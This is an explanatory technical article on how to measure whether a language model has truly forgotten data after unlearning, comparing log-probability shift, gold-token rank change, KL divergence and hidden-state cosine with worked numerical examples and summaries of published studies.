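# Measuring forgetting inside language models: log-probability shift, gold-token rank change, hidden-state cosine and KL divergence

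## What is unlearning, and why look past the model's answers?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen some of its training data. Some of the demand comes from law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask for the erasure of their personal data, and a language model trained on web text may have memorised some of it. Developers may also want to remove copyrighted books, or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. The clean solution is to delete the text and retrain from the start. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call this impractical for large models, so most methods instead fine-tune the finished model, training it a little further with the aim of making it forget.

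### The forget set, the retain set and three models

An unlearning experiment starts by dividing the data into a forget set, the examples whose influence the developer wants to remove, and a retain set, the examples on which the model should keep working as before. For *TOFU*, a widely used benchmark, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned models on all 200 and then tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors while keeping the rest. Because the authors are fictional, a model could have learned about them only from the fine-tuning data.

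An unlearning experiment involves three models. The original model was trained on all the data, including the forget set. The unlearned model is the original after an unlearning method has been applied. The never-taught model was trained the same way as the original but without the forget set; papers also call it the retrained model, the retain model or the oracle.

Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, define the task as finding an unlearned model whose output distribution is as close as possible to that of a model retrained without the forget set. By this definition, an unlearning method can also fail by overshooting, which means making the forgotten answer much less likely than it is under the retrained model.

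In practice, a developer has the original model but usually not a never-taught one, because producing it would require the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. Researchers therefore use invented facts and small models, which take little compute to retrain. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, teach a model made-up facts and then replay the same training stream without the forget set. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, does something similar with the birth cities of invented people, and the running example below uses that setting.

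### From hidden states to a ranked list of tokens

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It does this with a stack of layers (12 in GPT-2 Small and 28 in Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the two models in Kaleem's experiments). At each token position, every layer computes a hidden state, a vector (a long list of numbers) that the next layer takes as input.

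The prediction comes from the last layer's hidden state at the last position of the prompt. The model rescales that vector and multiplies it by a large matrix, the unembedding, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This yields one score per token, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

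The probabilities add up to one, so when one token's probability rises, the total for the others must fall. Lisbon can lose probability because its own logit fell or because the logits of other cities rose. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged. The difference between two tokens' logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If Lisbon has probability .80 and Porto .10, Lisbon is eight times as likely and its logit is higher by ln 8, or about 2.08.

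Researchers often use the natural logarithm of a token's probability, called the log-probability and measured in nats. A difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.72 in probability. Sorting the tokens by probability gives each one a rank, with rank 1 for the most likely. Under greedy decoding, the model appends the rank 1 token to the text and repeats the computation for the next position.

A lemma in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) shows that a small change in the logits produces only a small change in the log-probability of the correct token. The printed answer is much less stable. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in one logit can swap their order and change the answer.

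Most answers are several tokens long. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. Maini and colleagues correct for this by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Kaleem avoids the problem by using twelve cities whose names are each a single token in both models' vocabularies.

### Four unlearning methods

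Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by changing the model's weights to increase its prediction error on the forget set. That error has no upper limit, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the model soon drifts far from where it started and produces gibberish.

Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set to gradient ascent, so it minimises the retain error minus the forget error. Maini and colleagues found that this worked better than gradient ascent alone, though forgetting still reduced the model's general ability.

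Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimisation (NPO) to address the collapse that gradient ascent causes. NPO treats each forget-set answer as a response to avoid and minimises the average of (2/β) log(1 + (p_unlearned / p_original)^β), where p is the probability of that answer and β is a positive setting. As the answer's probability falls below its original level, the gradient that lowers it shrinks towards zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly under NPO than under gradient ascent.

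*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). One term in RMU's loss pushes the model's hidden states for forget-set text towards a fixed random vector at one chosen layer. A second term keeps the hidden states for retain-set text close to the original model's.

How much a measurement shows depends on the unlearning method. Gradient ascent and NPO train the model to lower the log-probability of the forgotten answer, and RMU trains it to change the direction of its hidden states. A large change in the quantity a method optimises confirms that the training ran as intended, but it is weak evidence of a deeper change in the model.

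### Suppression and removal

After unlearning, a model that used to name the right city may name a wrong one or decline to answer. In either case, the information may have been suppressed, meaning the model no longer gives it but it can still be found or recovered, or removed, meaning it cannot, as in a model that was never taught it. Ren and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as methods intended to remove information, and RMU as one intended to suppress it. They also discuss findings that many of the removal methods may only suppress it in practice. A legal duty to erase may call for removal, while a developer who only wants to keep a chatbot off a harmful topic might settle for suppression.

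A wrong answer shows only that some other token reached rank 1. Maini and colleagues describe an "illusion of forgetting", in which a model starts to answer wrongly under greedy decoding even though it gives the old answer the same probability as before. The correct answer's probability can also drop a long way without another answer overtaking it, so the output stays correct.

*Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) reports a clear case of the illusion. In a case study of a model that writes out its reasoning, the answers to eight problems changed from right to wrong after gradient ascent. In all eight, the correct final answer was at least as likely as before, but the worked solution leading up to it had become less likely, so the model made mistakes before it reached the answer.

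Refusals are even less informative. A developer can train a model to reply "I don't know" to any question about the forget set. The first token of that reply then gets most of the probability, regardless of what the hidden layers still encode. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own question-answering test, since an unlearned model may refuse to answer while retaining hazardous knowledge. Even measurements of behaviour alone can depend on the test's format. In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that multiple-choice scores often overstate how well unlearning has worked and don't capture what the model writes in free-form answers.

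The most direct evidence comes from models designed to suppress knowledge without erasing it from their lower layers. Kaleem ran NPO on a model that had learned the birth cities of 48 invented people in the forget set, freezing the lower layers so training could change only the upper ones. The hidden states leaving the frozen layers are therefore identical to the original model's and still encode whatever they did about the cities. Kaleem then used AUROC to compare how often these models and a model never taught the cities gave the right city. AUROC is the probability that a random score from one group exceeds a random score from the other, so 0.5 means the scores don't separate the groups. It was between 0.52 and 0.55 on the phrasings used in training, and between 0.51 and 0.58 on new phrasings.

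These models are small (the larger has about 600 million parameters), and the freeze artificially causes the suppression, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how often ordinary unlearning only hides a fact. But it does show that we can't conclude a model has lost information just because it no longer answers. Studies in which a little fine-tuning brought forgotten facts back are further evidence.

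Measuring probabilities instead of answers does not fully solve the problem. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) makes the same criticism of output-level metrics in general, because a model can satisfy them while recoverable traces remain in its hidden states. This criticism applies to three of the four measures below.

### The four measures and the access they need

Log-probability shift, rank change and KL divergence come from the model's output probabilities, while the cosine comes from its hidden states. Each measure compares two models on the same input. In the table, "gold token" means the token of the correct answer.

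| Measure | Calculation | Reading | Access needed to both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability shift | Gold token's log-probability in the unlearned model minus that in the original | 0: no change. Negative: less likely than before | Output: the probability of one token |
| Rank change | Gold token's rank in the unlearned model minus its rank in the original | 0: no change. Positive: pushed down the list | Output: the order of the tokens, down to the gold one |
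| KL divergence | How far one next-token distribution lies from another, in nats; the order of the two models matters | 0: identical. Never negative; larger means further apart | Output: the probabilities of the whole vocabulary |
| Hidden-state cosine | Cosine of the angle between the two models' hidden states at the same layer and position | 1: same direction. 0: at right angles. −1: opposite | Internal: the hidden states, usually by running the weights |

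The signs are easy to confuse because, when a fact becomes harder to get out of a model, the log-probability shift goes down and the rank change goes up. Papers also use different sign conventions. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) subtracts the unlearned model's log-probability from the original's and averages over the tokens of the response, so its "gap" is positive where the shift in the table is negative.

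Someone who can use a model only through an API may see output tokens and logits, as Li and colleagues assume an attacker can, but not hidden states. If the API returns only the few most likely tokens, the user can find the gold token's rank only when it is among them, and can't compute the full KL divergence.

The need for two models is often the harder constraint. Tiwary and colleagues point out that the provider holds both the original and the unlearned model, while outsiders can query only the deployed one. They cannot compute any of the four measures unless the original is also public. They can still measure properties of a single distribution, such as the probability of the top token or the overall uncertainty. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) uses both to look for traces of unlearning.

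### A five-city example

This small example shows the arithmetic. The prompt is a question about the birth city of an invented person, which the forget set lists as Lisbon. The numbers are made up, and the vocabulary has five tokens instead of the tens of thousands in a real one. Models A, B and C are three possible results of unlearning.

| Model | Lisbon (gold) | Porto | Madrid | Rome | Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
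| Original | .80 | .10 | .05 | .03 | .02 |
| Model A | .40 | .30 | .15 | .09 | .06 |
| Model B | .18 | .22 | .24 | .20 | .16 |
| Model C | .001 | .499 | .25 | .15 | .10 |

In models A and C, the probability that Lisbon lost has gone to the other cities in their original proportions, apart from rounding. Model B's distribution is nearly flat, as one would expect from a model whose training included nothing about this person, so B also represents the never-taught model. As an unlearned model, B therefore matches the target's outputs exactly on this prompt, but the table contains no hidden states to compare.

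Under greedy decoding, the original model and model A both output Lisbon, B outputs Madrid, and C outputs Porto. A test that counts correct answers would fail A and pass both B and C, although B still assigns Lisbon a probability of nearly one in five, compared with one in a thousand for C.

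## What does a change in the answer's log-probability show?

For a gold token g after a prompt x, the log-probability shift is

Δ = ln p_unlearned(g | x) − ln p_original(g | x)

which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. In the five-city example, the original model gives Lisbon .80. The shift is therefore ln(.40/.80) = −0.69 nats for model A, ln(.18/.80) = −1.49 for model B and ln(.001/.80) = −6.68 for model C.

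Because the shift depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, a fall from .80 to .40 counts the same as a fall from .0008 to .0004, although a user would notice only the first. From .80, Lisbon can gain at most 0.22 nats, but there is no limit to how much it can lose. A few very large falls can therefore dominate an average over the forget set, so the median is useful too.

### Answers of several tokens

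For a longer answer, researchers add up the shifts at each token. They use teacher forcing, which means that at each position both models receive the question and the preceding tokens of the correct answer, regardless of what either would have generated. This keeps the context identical for both models. The sum is the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole answer. Dividing it by the number of tokens gives the average shift per token, which equals the change in the logarithm of TOFU's length-adjusted answer probability (the geometric mean of the token probabilities).

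Neither the sum nor the mean shows where in the answer the change happened. Suppose the answer is a ten-token sentence ending in Lisbon, and unlearning lowers only the last token's log-probability, by 1.49 nats. The sum is −1.49 and the mean is −0.15. If unlearning instead lowered every token's log-probability by 0.15 nats, both scores would be practically the same, but the model would still give Lisbon a probability of about .69.

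Most tokens in a typical answer have nothing to do with the fact. In *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) marked the tokens that carry the sensitive information in TOFU's forget-set answers and found that they make up only 25.5 to 28.2 per cent. If unlearning changed only those tokens, the mean change over the whole answer would be about a quarter of the mean change in those tokens. The mean can also overstate forgetting. Qiu and colleagues point out that simple methods such as gradient ascent also train on the irrelevant tokens and often damage the model's general ability, so a large drop in the mean may partly reflect worse grammar. Some TOFU answers contain no fact at all. One says only that there is no public information about an author's upcoming books, so a lower probability for that sentence is not evidence of forgetting.

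Scoring only the tokens that carry the fact can still mislead, because names often span several tokens and the second half of a name is easy to predict from the first. Teacher forcing supplies that first half, so the later tokens can stay likely even if the model would never start the name on its own. Zhai and colleagues propose an unlearning method that targets only the first three tokens of each sensitive phrase and leaves the rest of the phrase out of the loss, and they find that it works about as well as training on every token. Such training should produce a large shift at the start of a name and possibly a small one further on, so someone who types the first few tokens might get the rest. It makes sense to report the shift for the first token of the name separately.

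### Over-suppression

The target is a shift of −1.49, which would lower the probability of Lisbon to .18, the same as in the never-taught model. Model A stops 0.80 nats short of that. Model C has by far the largest shift but not the best result, because it goes 5.19 nats past the target and makes Lisbon 180 times less likely than a model with no information about the person would.

This kind of overshooting is called over-suppression. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), which presents a toolkit for comparing unlearning methods and metrics, reports that gradient difference does this on TOFU.

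Suppressing an answer too strongly can reveal it. In model C, the second least likely city is Oslo, with a probability of .10, a hundred times that of Lisbon. Anyone who suspects that a developer made the model forget this person's birthplace can look for a city with an unusually low probability.

How far the probability should fall depends on the question. If twelve cities are equally plausible, a never-taught model gives each one a probability of 1/12, and the right shift from .80 is −2.26 nats. For an unusual surname, a never-taught model might give the correct token a probability of one in a million. The right shift would then be −13.6 nats, and model C's −6.68 would count as incomplete forgetting. So a shift is hard to interpret without an estimate of the never-taught model's probability, which varies somewhat from one retraining to the next.

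### Why training overshoots

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point because the error it increases has no upper limit. Each step pushes the gold token's logit down in proportion to 1 − p(g), the derivative of ln p(g) with respect to that logit. This factor is .20 when Lisbon has probability .80, .82 at the never-taught level of .18, and .999 at model C's .001, so the push gets stronger as the model forgets. Ordinary training has the same factor but pushes the logit up, so its push weakens as the model learns.

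Zhang and colleagues show in a simple classifier that gradient ascent can move the model by a roughly constant amount at each step, even for examples the model has already unlearned. On TOFU's smallest task, gradient ascent matched the never-taught model best at the sixth update and then got drastically worse. Stopping early would help, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in the best time to stop.

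NPO slows down because it multiplies each answer's gradient by a weight, which can be rewritten in terms of the log-probability shift of the whole answer:

weight = 2 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

The weight is 1 at the start, when the shift is zero. With β = 1, it is .67 for model A, .37 for model B and .0025 for model C, so training has almost stopped by the time it reaches C. With β = 0.1, one of the values that Zhai and colleagues tried, the weights are .97, .93 and .68, which hardly slows training on a one-token answer. Training slows sooner on long answers because the shifts of their tokens add up.

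The slower drift that Zhang and colleagues prove for NPO still has no upper limit. In logistic regression, the distance from the original model grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. NPO's weight also compares the unlearned model with the original and does not include the never-taught probability, so nothing in the formula makes NPO stop at .18.

### Where the lost probability goes

A fall in the gold token's probability doesn't show which tokens gained probability. Zhai and colleagues argue that gradient ascent mainly lowers the gold token's logit and leaves the gaps between the other logits unchanged. The other tokens then gain the lost probability in proportion to their original probabilities. If the gold token's probability falls from p to p′, every other token's probability is multiplied by (1 − p′)/(1 − p). As p′ approaches zero, the probability of a token that started at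 s approaches s/(1 − p).

The example follows this rule. In model A, the factor is .60/.20 = 3, so Porto rises from .10 to .30. In model C, the factor is .999/.20, or almost 5, so Porto rises to about .50.

Suppose the second token were Lisboa, the Portuguese name for Lisbon, instead of Porto. Model C would then answer correctly, but the shift for the gold token would still be −6.68. The combined probability of the two names would fall from .90 before unlearning to .50 after it, a shift of only −0.59. When an answer has several acceptable forms, their probabilities should be added before taking the logarithm.

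Fixed proportions are a simplification. Differentiating ln p(g) shows that gradient ascent also raises every other logit in proportion to that token's current probability. At the start, it raises Porto's logit five times as much as Oslo's, so Porto, the runner-up, gains more than its proportional share. In a real network, tokens also share weights, so training against Lisbon could lower Lisboa's logit too if the model represents the two names similarly.

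The experimental evidence that synonyms replace forgotten answers is indirect. Zhai and colleagues use a loss that pulls the K most likely tokens towards a common logit, so that a synonym should lose its lead along with the target. When they set K to 1, the model's score for general ability fell to about 0.0001, and they attribute this to probability moving to synonyms. But that score comes from questions outside the forget set, so it can't show that synonyms replaced the forgotten answers. The argument is a good reason to check for synonyms, but it doesn't establish how often they replace the answers.

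### When the working and the final answer disagree

Choosing which tokens to score is even harder when a model writes out its reasoning. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* tests this on the skill of solving mathematics problems. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 2,048 school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, using rewards that a program can verify.

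The forget set was 150 problems in counting and probability, geometry, and number theory from MATH, a harder benchmark. To check for damage, the researchers used 200 MATH problems from other categories and 256 GSM8K problems. They ran 50 steps of gradient ascent on either all the weights (the full update) or only 96 of the 112 weight matrices in the attention layers (the restricted update). They then averaged the log-probability shift separately over the tokens of the worked solution and the few tokens of the final answer.

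| Measurement | Before unlearning | Restricted update | Full update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-set problems solved, of 150 | 45 | 37 | 22 |
| Other MATH problems solved, of 200 | 77 | 76 | 56 |
| GSM8K problems solved, of 256 | 188 | 190 | 172 |
| Shift per token, worked solution | 0 | −0.0117 | −0.143 |
| Shift per token, final answer | 0 | +0.078 | +0.975 |

After the full update, the model solved fewer than half as many forget-set problems as before, yet the tokens of the correct final answers became about 2.7 times as likely on average. Someone who measured only the probability of the final answers would conclude that the model had improved on these problems.

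For long reasoning, the sum of the token shifts is more informative than their mean. The worked solution's mean shift of −0.0117 has the right sign but is small, making each token about 1 per cent less likely on average. Over a solution of, say, 200 tokens, that adds up to −2.3 nats, which makes the whole solution about ten times less likely.

Teacher forcing probably explains part of the disagreement. The final answer comes after the working, so if the test supplies the correct working, the model only has to read off the result. When the model writes its own solution, it may never reach that point. This would explain why the answer stayed likely, but not why it became so much more likely.

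An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. The earlier reinforcement learning shifted the mean log-probability by −0.0002 per token, although about 40 per cent of the tokens became more likely. Reporting the share of tokens that became more likely would reveal this and takes almost no extra work.

The table also hints at overshooting. The full update left the model worse at the forget-set problems than the base model, which solved 34 of the 150 before any fine-tuning. The study covers mathematical reasoning in two small models, and factual answers may behave differently. For reasoning, though, its results strongly support scoring the working and the final answer separately, and also letting the model write its own solutions.

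### Answer probability and the truth ratio

TOFU introduced two related measurements, the length-adjusted answer probability and the truth ratio, which score one model at a time without subtracting the original model's score. For the truth ratio, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase each correct answer and write five wrong answers in a similar format. The ratio is the average length-adjusted probability of the wrong answers divided by that of the paraphrase. They score a paraphrase because fine-tuning may have inflated the probability of the exact wording it used.

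Later work has changed the formula. *Replay What Matters* (2026) takes a geometric mean of the wrong answers' probabilities. Dorna and colleagues divide the right answer's probability by the sum of the right and wrong answers' probabilities, so a higher score means more knowledge. They also describe a version used for TOFU that takes the smaller of the ratio and its inverse.

The next table shows three versions for the five-city example. It uses the average of the four other cities as the wrong answer and Lisbon itself instead of a paraphrase.

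| Model | Wrong ÷ right | Smaller of that ratio and its inverse | Right ÷ (right + wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Model A | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Model B (never-taught) | 1.14 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Model C | 250 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

In the middle column, the original model and model C both score close to zero, so a low value can mean either that the model kept the fact or that training over-suppressed it. Whether a higher truth ratio is better also depends on the version used. *Confess What You Know* (2026) treats a higher ratio as better on every dataset, including the forget set. That is reasonable for the middle column, but in the last column it would favour the model that had forgotten nothing. The same paper counts a lower answer probability on the forget set as better forgetting, which ranks model C above the never-taught model.

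TOFU avoids this by using the never-taught model as its reference. It computes the truth ratio for every forget-set question under both the unlearned model and the never-taught one, then compares the two distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between their cumulative curves. TOFU calls the test's p-value forget quality. Zhang and colleagues take a value above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting. But a high p-value only means that the test detected no difference, and it could miss a modest one in TOFU's smallest forget set, which has just 40 questions.

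Comparing right answers with wrong ones seems to help. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models on the forget-set facts in various formats and 30 on similar data without them, then checked how well each metric separated the two groups. The AUROC was 0.95 for their truth ratio, which compares right and wrong answers, 0.82 for the probability of the original answer and 0.71 for the probability of the paraphrase alone. The ratio may do better because it cancels out some of the effect of an answer's style, which can raise the probability of right and wrong answers together.

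Scoring the paraphrase can also mislead, because the model may still remember the original wording. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make Llama 3.1 8B forget 1 per cent of TOFU. They report forget quality as the base-10 logarithm of a p-value, where 0 is a perfect match. Unlearning raised it from −20.73 to −5.03, a seemingly large improvement, although −5.03 is still a p-value of about 1 in 100,000. Scoring the original wording instead gave −31.05. The model could still recite some of the answers word for word, including that one invented author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer.

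## When does the correct token's rank show that forgetting is incomplete?

The rank of a gold token g is one more than the number of tokens with a higher probability:

r(g) = 1 + (number of tokens i with p(i) > p(g))

The rank change is r(g) in the unlearned model minus r(g) in the original model. Softmax keeps the logits in the same order, so the logits alone are enough to find the rank.

| Model | Cities, most to least likely | Rank of Lisbon | Rank change | Log-probability shift |
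|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Lisbon, Porto, Madrid, Rome, Oslo | 1 | | |
| Model A | Lisbon, Porto, Madrid, Rome, Oslo | 1 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Model B (never-taught) | Madrid, Porto, Rome, Lisbon, Oslo | 4 | +3 | −1.49 |
| Model C | Porto, Madrid, Rome, Oslo, Lisbon | 5 | +4 | −6.68 |

Lisbon's rank differs by only one place between models B and C, although it is 180 times as likely in B. A token's rank does limit how high its probability can be. If a token is at rank r, at least r tokens, including itself, are at least as likely, so its probability is at most 1/r. A token at rank 100 can't have a probability above 1 per cent. But rank sets no useful lower limit, because a token at rank 1 may have a probability of .80 or, if the distribution is nearly flat, .001.

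Qiu and colleagues argue for using ranks anyway, because token probabilities vary so much from one position to the next that their averages are unstable, while ranks are spread more evenly.

Under the definition above, two tokens that tie for first place both have rank 1, though greedy decoding can output only one of them. Ties between logits are common because many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that stores numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125. Recomputing the final multiplication in 32-bit precision removes most ties.

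### The warning rule

A rank change of zero or less on a forget-set fact is a warning of incomplete forgetting. This rule makes most sense when the original model had the answer at rank 1. A change of zero then means the answer is still the most likely token, so greedy decoding still outputs it, however far its probability fell.

That fall can be large. Suppose Lisbon drops from .80 to .01 and the remaining probability spreads over several hundred tokens, none above .01. The log-probability shift is −4.38 nats, almost 3 nats past the never-taught level. The shift alone would suggest that the model has forgotten the answer, but Lisbon still ranks first and the model still gives it.

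A positive rank change is much weaker evidence that unlearning worked. If Porto has a probability of .41 and Lisbon .40, the rank change is +1, but the model will still output Lisbon about two times in five when sampling.

No published paper appears to give a numerical cutoff for rank change, such as +10 or +100. The warning rule is a convention drawn from the definition, since at zero the answer has not lost its place. (Statistical rank tests on losses are a different use of the word, because they sort examples by loss and not tokens by probability.)

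### When the answer moves up the list

No token can rank above 1, so the lowest possible rank change is 1 minus the original rank. That minimum is zero when the original model ranked the correct token first, so the change can be negative only where the original model ranked another token higher, which may happen when a test paraphrases the question.

Here is an example with made-up numbers for a paraphrased prompt:

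| Model | Token 1 | Token 2 | Gold token | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | .45 | .30 | .20 | .03 | .02 |
| Unlearned | .70 | .10 | .15 | .03 | .02 |

The gold token's probability fell by a quarter, a shift of −0.29 nats, but it rose from rank 3 to rank 2 because token 2 lost even more. If token 2 is a wrong city, unlearning has suppressed a wrong answer more than the right one. If it is another name for the right city, the combined probability of the two names has halved from .50 to .25, and the rise in rank is a misleading warning.

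Real answers can also become more likely after unlearning. In *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning*, the final answers gained an average of 0.975 nats per token, so the geometric mean of their tokens' probabilities was at most .38 beforehand. Some tokens may have started below rank 1 and moved up, but this is a guess because the paper measured log-probabilities and not ranks.

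### False alarms

The rule gives a false alarm when the original model never knew the answer. If the gold token is at rank 500 before and after unlearning, the change is zero, but there was nothing to forget. A move from 500 to 3,000 would look like a great success but be just as uninformative. This is a practical problem. Qiu and colleagues list incomplete memorisation of the forget set among the flaws of constructed datasets, and they note that safety benchmarks such as WMDP require removing knowledge whether or not the model had it. The remedy is to apply the rule only to answers that the original model ranked at or near 1.

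The later tokens of a name can cause another false alarm. Teacher forcing supplies the earlier tokens, so even a model that was never taught the fact may rank the correct next token first. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) compares a model before and after unlearning on 300 questions and answers about the novelist Stephen King. The model's predictions changed mostly on the first token of each name or phrase that carried the knowledge, and later tokens were largely unaffected. A test that counts every token would therefore show no change for many of them, even if the model could no longer start the name.

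A never-taught model can also guess some answers. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, asked Llama 3.1 8B models the 400 questions in TOFU's largest forget set. GPT-4o judged five times whether each answer revealed specific information that a reader couldn't infer from the question, and the majority verdict counted. The original model revealed such information for 98.25 per cent of the questions, and the never-taught model for 23.75 per cent (95 questions).

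One of those questions asks what inspiration an invented author, Elvin Mammadov, took from his home city of Baku. The correct answer mentions its rich culture, history and bustling life. The never-taught model, which had learned about other TOFU authors but not this one, answered with its rich history, diverse culture and lively atmosphere. Arguably, anybody could infer this from the question, which would mean the judge was too strict and 23.75 per cent is too high. But that would make the problem for the warning rule worse. If the right words are that easy to guess, some of them will be at rank 1 in a model that never saw the answer, and successful unlearning should produce a rank change of zero for those words.

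Kim and colleagues conclude that matching the never-taught model is not enough, and they aim to reveal as little as possible. A developer who shares that aim would want the correct answer to lose rank 1 even when the model could have guessed it without the data. For a developer who wants the model to behave as if it had never seen the data, pushing a guessable answer down the list is over-suppression.

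The same experiment gives a good reason to test more than one wording. GPT-4o also rewrote the questions to leave out the author's name, for example by asking about the father of "a Taiwanese author known for leadership books". After RMU, the model revealed the forgotten information for only 4 per cent of the direct questions. For the indirect questions, the rate was 14.55 per cent, hardly below the original model's 15.6 and far above the never-taught model's 3.6. These figures come from judging generated answers, not from measuring ranks, but they suggest that the gold token's rank could fall a long way on the wording used for unlearning and barely change on another.

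### Why the mean misleads

Ranks run from 1 to the size of the vocabulary, which can be 50,000 or more, so one token can dominate an average. If 100 gold tokens start at rank 1 and, after unlearning, 99 are still there but one has dropped to rank 50,000, the mean rank rises from 1 to about 501.

| Statistic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank | 1 | 500.99 |
| Median rank | 1 | 1 |
| Share of tokens in the top 10 | 100% | 99% |
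| Mean of 1/rank | 1 | 0.99 |

The model has kept 99 of the 100 answers, but the mean rank change of about +500 wrongly suggests thorough forgetting. Ranks may be more stable than probabilities and easier to compare at a single position, but one very large change can distort their plain average.

The median rank change can also mislead, because it is zero whenever fewer than half the tokens change rank. If 51 tokens stayed at rank 1 and 49 dropped to rank 50,000, the median change would be zero. It would also be zero if unlearning changed the ranks of only the tokens that carry a fact and the test included every token in the answer, since most tokens in a typical answer carry no fact.

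A useful report gives the ranks before and after unlearning, the median, and the share of answers still in the top k for more than one k, such as 1, 10 and 100. It computes these on the first token of each fact. Both ranks are needed because a change from 1 to 10 means something different from a change from 500 to 509, although both are +9.

### Reciprocal rank and the top-hit ratio

The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank, and its average over many tokens is the mean reciprocal rank. In the five-city example, the reciprocal rank is 1 for the original model and model A, .25 for B and .20 for C. Falling from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers it by .5, while falling from 100 to 50,000 lowers it by less than .01. A single huge fall therefore can't dominate the average, but the score also barely changes once an answer has left the top few places. The top-hit ratio is the share of gold tokens that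 rank among the m most likely tokens, which is the same as the share in the top k.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, use both scores to test whether methods for rewriting facts in a model can also make it forget them, by changing the stored answer to a refusal. After gradient ascent on 40 real-world facts, Llama 2 7B had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.00 on both the forget set and the retain set, and its answers to both contained none of the right words. The scores fell this far because the model as a whole had stopped working properly.

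In the same comparison, an editing method called GRACE caused no forgetting at all on invented contracts, and the model's answers contained every word of the correct ones. Yet its mean reciprocal rank on the forget set was only 0.25. If every target token had ranked first where the researchers scored it, the mean would have been 1. The score evidently depends on which positions and prompts are included, so 0.25 doesn't mean that the answer tokens typically ranked fourth. It makes sense to compare such scores only when the procedure is identical, and to include the original model's score as a baseline.

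### Exposure

Exposure applies the same idea to whole secrets. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced it for canaries, which are random secrets (an invented number, for example) that researchers plant in the training data. They calculate how likely the model makes each possible secret and find the position of the planted one in that list:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the secret)

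With 1,024 candidates, a secret has an exposure of 10 at rank 1, 1 at rank 512, and 0 in last place. Halving the rank adds 1 to the exposure. The logarithm keeps extreme ranks from dominating, but the scale depends on the number of candidates. An exposure of 10 is the maximum here but would be half the maximum with about a million candidates.

Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, notes that a secret the model has not memorised ranks in the middle of the list on average, where exposure is about 1. He also warns that averages over several canaries are confusing, partly because the average exposure is not the exposure at the average rank. If the model has memorised nothing, every rank is equally likely, and for a long list the mean exposure is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44. An average of 1.44 after unlearning would therefore not be evidence of leftover memory.

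This calculation ranks the candidates only against each other. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) points out that a secret can rank first among them without greedy decoding ever producing it, because the model may write something that isn't on the list. Exposure can therefore detect slight memorisation when generated text shows none. In the five-city example, a model trained to refuse could give "I" most of the probability and still rank Lisbon first among the cities. Lisbon would have dropped at least one place in the whole vocabulary but kept its place among the cities, so reporting both ranks would reveal the refusal.

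Exposure can also go too low. The original formula has a minimum of zero, but *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024) uses generalised versions that can be negative, and treats a negative value as a sign of "over-unlearning". The paper applies an exposure threshold of 0.5 in one analysis, but this doesn't translate into a cutoff for how far a token's rank in the vocabulary should change.

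### Editing the rank directly

Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024), in *REVS*, turn rank from a measurement into a target. Their method changes selected weights until a sensitive token falls to a chosen rank:

1. At each layer, multiply the output of the feed-forward part (the component that processes each position separately) by the unembedding matrix. This gives a score for every token, and so a rank for the sensitive one. Keep the layers where it is near the top.
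2. In those layers, find neurons that are strongly active on the prompt and that promote the sensitive token. A neuron here is one column of the feed-forward part's second weight matrix.
3. Convert each neuron into scores over the vocabulary, lower the sensitive token's score until it reaches the desired rank, and convert the result back into weights.
4. Stop when the token's rank in the layer's output is low enough or the number of edited neurons reaches a limit.

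An email address spans several tokens, and extracting it requires all of them. REVS therefore edits only the two rarest tokens, which also avoids most of the word pieces that are predictable from earlier ones.

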